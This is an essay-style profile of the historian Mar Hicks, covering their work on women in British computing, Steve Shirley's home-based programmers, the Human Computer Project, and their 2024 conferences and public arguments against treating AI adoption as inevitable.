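Hicks edited the essay collection *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021) with the historian Thomas Mullaney, the media scholar Benjamin Peters and Kavita Philip, who studies the history and politics of technology. Hicks writes on their website that the book aims to connect the history of technology to present problems and explain how people can begin to combat them. Its subjects range from civil rights to the fossil fuels computing consumes, and one chapter is about why voice assistants fail to understand some accents. New Scientist, the Los Angeles Review of Books and Public Books reviewed the collection between April and June 2021.

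Hicks's own chapter, *Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, takes its title from programmers' slang, in which a bug is an accidental fault and a feature is something the designers intended. Hicks argues that British managers deliberately kept women out of senior computing jobs so that power would stay with the people who already had it.

Much of the chapter condenses the 2017 book, with some additions. In the mid-1960s, when the labor shortage was at its worst, the Civil Service let a number of women into its new, higher programming grades, but only from office grades. By mid-1967 the shortage had eased and the old preference for men returned. Women in the machine operator class, who knew the machines best, were shut out throughout, so rank mattered as well as gender.

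Hicks also writes about the end of the British Empire, when officials hoped that exporting computers would give Britain influence in newly independent countries. They insisted on British machines for their own government's work, partly because they feared that foreign suppliers could gain similar influence in London. When British companies set up computer installations in India, they followed the British custom of having women punch the data. Indian companies that installed British machines themselves more often employed men and women together, and sometimes only men. This brief example is good evidence that the equipment did not determine who operated it.

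In the chapter, Hicks answers the objection that American employers discriminated too, yet their industry flourished. Hicks attributes the difference mainly to the size of the American workforce and the country's postwar wealth, not to fairer hiring. On this account, a large, rich country can waste skilled people for longer before the damage shows.

Hicks eventually makes the much broader claim that technological systems normally preserve existing hierarchies. Britain's computer staffing, dating services and pension records all fit this claim. But Hicks chose these cases, and a fair test would also need cases chosen without knowing their outcomes.

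### Answering the Google memo

The chapter opens with a talk Hicks gave at Google in 2017. Afterward, a woman engineer asked whether women simply liked computing less than men did. That August, the same question became international news when an internal memo by Google engineer James Damore spread online and the company fired him. According to Communications of the ACM, Damore mainly argued that biological differences could partly explain why technology companies employed fewer women than men.

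Hicks replied in The Washington Post on August 9 with *Memo to the Google memo writer*, and in The Conversation the next day. In the Post article, Hicks called the memo a "screed" and compared it to earlier attempts to play down women's contributions when women seemed to be gaining power. In a short post on their website, *The History of Computing is More Relevant Than Ever*, Hicks summarized the argument that women predominated in computing while employers thought technical work unimportant, and that women's disappearance from the field had "everything to do with structural discrimination" and little to do with innate differences.

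This history is strong evidence against the idea that women cannot do the work. It is also evidence against any purely biological explanation, because Misa's figures show that women's share of American computing jobs has risen and fallen within a single lifetime, too quickly for biological change to explain. But Damore claimed that biology was only a partial cause, and his argument was about interest as well as ability. Employers steered women into machine work, so their presence there is weak evidence of what they would have chosen. Hicks shows that discrimination can produce a large gap by itself, but archival research cannot establish whether differences in interest contribute to today's gap.

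### Steve Shirley and working from home

In February 2022 Hicks wrote again about Stephanie "Steve" Shirley's company, Freelance Programmers, in an article for Wired. History News Network carries the opening of the article under the title *Women in Tech have been Pulling the Second Shift for Decades*. Hicks's longer account, "The Baby and the Black Box", appeared that year as a chapter in Abbate and Dick's *Abstractions and Embodiments*. It uses interviews with Shirley and the recollections of her technical director, Ann Moffatt.

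The chapter describes how people programmed without a computer at hand. The software for Concorde's flight recorder had to analyze sensor readings after every flight, not only after a crash, and some sensors took ten readings a second. Moffatt and 11 other women wrote the code at home in pencil. A driver took the sheets to a punching service and brought the results back for checking, then delivered the cards to a computer center outside London, where the company rented time on a mainframe. Machine time was so expensive that Shirley let one capable programmer go for using too much of it.

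Clients suspected that the company was a sweatshop, so Moffatt showed some of them what the programmers earned. She recalled that the clients' own office staff were often half as productive as the programmers. She was not a neutral judge, since she was a manager at the company, but about 70% of its contracts in the mid-1960s were repeat business.

Hicks admires the company but does not present it as a solution. It changed who could work as a programmer, but its employees were still responsible for childcare and kept their careers by doing it alongside paid work. *The issue of double work for women in tech isn’t going away*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also highlights this point from the Wired article. Many more women had to do both at once during the COVID-19 pandemic.

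After Shirley's death in 2025, Hicks shared the chapter on a mailing list for historians of computing. Hicks had written in it that employers and custom "all but required" women to leave work when they married. In the list's thread, Coopersmith's *Steve Shirley obit* (2025), Brian Carpenter doubted that computer companies imposed such a rule. His late wife had joined one in 1967, after marrying, and had become a team leader. He thought that by then a first child was more likely than a wedding to interrupt a career, and that the pressure came from families at least as much as from employers.

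Hicks welcomed the examples but stood by the sentence, pointing out that it did not contain the word "required". Their interviews and archival documents showed employers pushing women out over engagements and marriages well after the 1960s. Carpenter's examples show that some women stayed, which Hicks had not denied. Personnel records with the dates of marriages, births and departures could show how common each pattern was.

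### The book in progress

Hicks's website describes an upcoming book about how people resisted large digital systems in the early electronic age. It will include chapters on the long history of algorithmic bias against transgender people and on the connections between computing and queer history, so it will probably build on the pensions research. The description gives no title, publisher or publication date, and it is unclear whether Hicks still plans to use *Digital Resistance*, the title from their 2018–2019 fellowship.

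According to the biography that accompanies *From IBM to Hinge*, Hicks is working on a different subject, the dot-com boom and bust, when investors poured money into internet companies in the late 1990s and many of them then collapsed. This may be a second book or a change of plan.

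## Public work on artificial intelligence at Virginia

Hicks moved to Virginia in 2023, when companies were urging everyone to try generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. Hicks has continued to study women's computing work there, and has also argued in public against the claim that widespread adoption of a technology is inevitable and people can only adapt.

### The lab and the Human Computer Project

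The Digital History Lab at Virginia takes undergraduate and graduate researchers. According to the UVA School of Data Science, they study the people, places and infrastructure behind digital technologies as well as the machines, and help write histories that the public can use to think about present and future technology.

Margot Lee Shetterly wrote *Hidden Figures* (2016), about four Black women who worked as mathematicians and engineers at NASA. In 2014 she founded the Human Computer Project, a nonprofit, to recover the names of the many other women who did such work, often calculating by hand. Berry (2024), in *News in Brief*, announced the University of Virginia's partnership with Shetterly on January 24, 2024. The university's *Hidden Figures Author Partners with UVA* names Hicks as a co-director of the project, with Shetterly and the mathematician Ken Ono, who helped persuade the provost's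 office to join.

The first task is a census of the women who held professional jobs between 1935 and 1980 at NASA or its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Students search archives and collect oral histories, then write a biographical sketch and a data record for each woman, according to The Human Computer Project. Its partners include the National Security Agency and the Smithsonian American Women's History Museum. Later phases will add other government agencies, private industry, the military and universities. Hicks wrote on the historians' mailing list, in Coopersmith and Hicks, that only Virginia students could take part for at least the first year. Hicks hoped to bring in other universities afterward.

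Shetterly says employers classified the women's jobs as clerical, but she mainly wants to know why so many women held them and what worked. Hicks's *Programmed Inequality* is mostly about what went wrong. The census could help with both questions if the students record job grades and dates as well as names. Historians could then see how often NASA promoted women, which they cannot learn from Misa's lists of conference attendees.

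### The 2024 conferences

Hicks and Erik Linstrum, a historian at the University of Virginia, held an online conference called "Rethinking the Inevitability of AI" on July 18, 2024. In an interview with the university later that year, Hicks said the conference was a response to events in 2023, when companies told people to start using generative AI immediately and school districts and university administrators passed the message on to teachers. Hicks thought everyone was being asked to test unfinished products, and that many people, especially in the humanities, felt they had skipped the discussion of whether to adopt them.

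The other reason was energy. Technology companies that had spent years trying to cut their emissions were missing their climate goals or openly abandoning them, and Microsoft was looking into nuclear reactors to power its AI. In the call for papers, which the University of Virginia's *Conference Program for July 18, 2024* (2024) reproduces, Hicks and Linstrum cited an International Energy Agency warning that data centers might double their energy use by 2026. They also wrote that several industries had cut jobs prematurely, expecting AI to do the work.

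The UVA Environmental Institute says it gave the two organizers a Spark Grant. The history department and the School of Data Science also contributed. The University of Virginia's *Conference Schedule and Program for July 18th, 2024* (2024) lists seven panels.

| Panel | One of its papers |
|---|---|
| Europe and AI's History | Ksenia Tatarchenko on Soviet cybernetics and the limits of technocratic projects |
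| Geographies of Data Centers | Ali Fard on AI and the cloud |
| International Energy Consumption | Patrick Brodie and Patrick Bresnihan on disputes over data and energy in Ireland |
| Losing the Forest and the Trees | Nathan Ensmenger on FORPLAN, a computer system for managing forests |
| Hidden Designs, Hidden Costs | Laura Carter on the roots of enthusiasm for AI in British child protection |
| Consumption and Energy in Context | Miranda Gabbot on water use by data centers near Barcelona |
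| Error Codes | Zachary Loeb on Y2K |

Mél Hogan, a media scholar at Queen's University in Ontario, gave the keynote. She proposed the word "datalgia" for the distress people feel when they come to know the natural world more through data and simulations than through their senses. She modeled it on "solastalgia", the philosopher Glenn Albrecht's term for grief at damage to one's home environment. Hicks concluded from the talk that turning people into data is never neutral, because it reduces them to whatever is most useful to computers and to those who control them. The British pensions computer, which set aside transgender people's accounts, is an example from Hicks's own research.

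Hicks chaired the last panel and singled out Loeb's paper. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Loeb argued that little broke down in 2000 because large numbers of programmers had spent the late 1990s fixing the code, though many people now remember Y2K as a scare invented by the media. Hicks uses the story against people who say that AI's problems will sort themselves out. It answers that complacency well, but it gives less support to refusing a technology, since organizations fixed their computers and kept them. The programmers also knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and nobody knows either of these things about the social effects of AI.

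A second conference, subtitled "Assimilation and Refusal in The History of AI", followed on December 6, 2024, because there were more good papers than one day could hold. The University of Virginia's *Program for December 6, 2024 Conference* (2024) includes a keynote by Tamara Kneese of Data & Society and seven more panels, with more on labor, education and race than in July. Diletta Huyskes of the University of Milan gave a talk called "Inventing Inevitability" on the human choices behind AI's effects. Judging by the titles, no speaker at either event set out to defend rapid adoption, so the conferences were probably better at developing the criticism than at testing it.

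It is not clear whether the conferences led to any publications. The call for papers mentioned a possible special issue of a journal or edited book, and Hicks and Linstrum also planned to write a history of AI's environmental impacts. The UVA Environmental Institute's *Rethinking the Inevitability of AI* lists the project's outcomes as the conferences, a presentation and some media coverage. The list includes no book or journal issue, though its newest dated item is from August 2025, more than a year after the first conference.

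### Hicks's statements on AI

Hicks commented on AI before moving to Virginia. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Ask Delphi, a program that answered ethical questions. Its makers had trained it on 1.7 million human judgments, some of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In *Ethical AI Trained on Reddit Posts Said Genocide is OK*, which Vice published that November, Hicks told Gault that opening the program to the public seemed irresponsible, because users who phrased a question the right way could get answers that approved of war crimes. Hicks also objected to the project's aim, saying that deploying AI ethically "is a very different thing than teaching the systems ethics" and that teaching them ethics hides human responsibility by handing the decision to a machine.

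This is the closest Hicks is known to have come to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Hicks's other known statements on AI concern labor, power, energy and adoption. Hicks has no known position on whether AI could wipe out humanity or on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. The objection to Delphi is a fair warning to any company that treats training as the end of its duties, but a developer can train a system to refuse to help with a murder and still be answerable for what the system does.

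In *The Unexpected History of Computing with Mar Hicks*, an episode of the feminism and technology podcast *The Good Robot*, Hicks said that companies were releasing test versions as if they were finished, and that other companies were buying and deploying them. Hicks argued that asking companies to do better would not work while they had strong financial reasons to carry on, and wanted laws and an agency to enforce them. Hicks also said that class action lawsuits can be very effective but are slow. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) carried the episode on August 31, 2023, but the conversation is probably some months older, because a host introduces Hicks as based at Illinois Tech.

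Hicks thought better engineering was not enough for some systems. Facial recognition that works equally well on Black and white faces might lead to fewer false arrests, but the police would still use it to watch people. Hicks said the public may need to "put the brakes on" development in such cases.

In October 2023 Hicks told a University of Virginia interviewer that chief executives who hoped to replace workers with text generators really wanted to keep "the power of certain people over everyone else", not to gain efficiency. Hicks said that every technological system depends on workers, and that whole countries have suffered from overlooking this.

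Fast Company published *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable* on August 21, 2025. In its introduction, the magazine says that when executives announce that AI will replace jobs, or that a business must use it to stay competitive, their statements can be understood as marketing that creates hype, wins users and eventually deskills jobs. It adds that people who know the work then leave, and the systems they maintained become brittle. The magazine's account fits what Hicks said in 2023 about workers and marketing.

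The closest British parallel is the government's turn to large mainframes in the late 1960s, when officials hoped to need fewer computer workers. Until then, managers had mostly replaced women with men rather than people with machines.

The claim about power is the hardest of these to test. An employer who replaces a worker with cheaper software gains both money and control, so the decision alone does not reveal the motive. The British case is persuasive because managers kept preferring men even though the work visibly suffered. Comparable evidence about AI would be that companies kept replacing staff after finding that the software cost more or did worse. The better the software gets, the more likely a company is replacing staff only to save money, though its workers lose bargaining power either way.

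### Accuracy, money and energy since 2023

In the October 2023 interview, Hicks called text generators inaccurate, biased and untested, while companies were selling them as a cure-all for writing and programming. This is out of date as a description of what AI can do, most clearly in programming. In March 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that the length of the tasks they could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. It has kept growing quickly since.

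METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Someone still has to notice when the model fails, and a company that has let its experienced programmers go may have nobody who can. So the argument about deskilling can still hold even though progress has made the argument about accuracy out of date, at least until models can reliably check their own work.

Hicks's remarks about money have aged in much the same way. On the podcast they suggested that the "gravy train" of venture capital might be nearly over, since technology stocks had been falling. In the 2024 interview they said they had heard many people say that the AI "bubble" might be bursting. Neither happened on that timetable. Investment in AI and the leading companies' revenue kept growing strongly. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the industry was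 relying more on borrowing. A crash is still possible, but one in 2027 or later would not make the earlier talk of a bursting bubble right.

Hicks's case about AI's use of energy and water is stronger for whole regions than for individual users. In October 2023 they said that even casual use of text generators might do significant environmental damage. According to the University of Michigan's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers Factsheet*, training a model can take as much energy as hundreds of millions of answers. Each answer therefore uses very little, although a popular model may give so many that together they use more energy than the training. The factsheet also says that two-thirds of American data center construction since 2022 has been in regions short of water, and that data centers can raise local electricity prices and strain the grid. These problems affect people who live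 nearby whether or not they use AI.

The economist Meghan Busse, in KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?*, thinks worrying about each query may be the wrong approach. She asks whether demand for AI will lock in decades of extra fossil fuel use or speed up investment in clean energy. Cho (2026), in *The Paradox of AI and Climate*, weighs what AI consumes against its potential to benefit the environment.

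Hicks and Linstrum's project description leaves less room for that kind of weighing. They write that AI's potential value "is dwarfed by its costs", especially the environmental ones, and that institutions often fail to consider or even measure those costs. The criticism of institutions is reasonable, but if the costs often go unmeasured, the claim that they dwarf the value is hard to support. The description also dates from the early years of generative AI, before much of the value had appeared.

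### Can anyone refuse?

Whether people can choose not to adopt AI is a separate question from whether it works. A school or town can decide to do without a useful tool, and a bad one can spread because everybody feels obliged to buy it. Other scholars share Hicks's view on this point, including Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who told the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to build and who benefits.

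Schools provide some evidence that large institutions can refuse AI, at least for a time. Hicks described school districts as pushing AI on teachers in 2023, but the two largest in the United States had begun by refusing it. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release, and New York City did the same in January 2023. New York dropped its block in May 2023, and school policies have kept changing since. Neither district could do much about what students used at home.

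Unlike schools, however, companies can go out of business if their competitors adopt AI. If a firm's rivals use AI to cut their prices, the firm has to adopt it too or lose customers, even if it would rather not. Each rival is in the same position, so all of them may adopt AI even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. A historian interviewed by The Bowdoin Orient (2026) agreed that human choices drive technology, but thought that people were rushing ahead with AI largely because no one wanted to be left behind. On this view, executives who say that a business must use AI to compete may be right even if they are also marketing it.

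Hicks's own best-known book gives some support to this reply, since it describes how a country made bad choices in computing and lost its lead to competitors.

Hicks's answer is to change the incentives for everyone at once. On the podcast they named law, labor organizing, consumer pressure and local protest as ways to do this, and admitted that it would be "a very heavy lift". A rule that binds every firm in a market removes the fear of being undercut by a rival there, so domestic competition is more a reason for regulation than proof that adoption is inevitable.

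Competition between countries is harder to deal with, because no legislature can bind them all. Hicks expected the most useful rules to come from countries where technology lobbyists have less influence than in the United States, which would leave many of the largest AI companies under weaker rules at home. Kerry McInerney, one of the podcast's hosts, said that American companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid regulation, and that Chinese companies are in fact regulated. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist's article in Discover, similarly argues that talk of a military AI arms race distracts from the possibility of agreeing on limits with adversaries. Such an agreement would answer the competition argument, but governments would have to negotiate it and find a way to verify each other's compliance.
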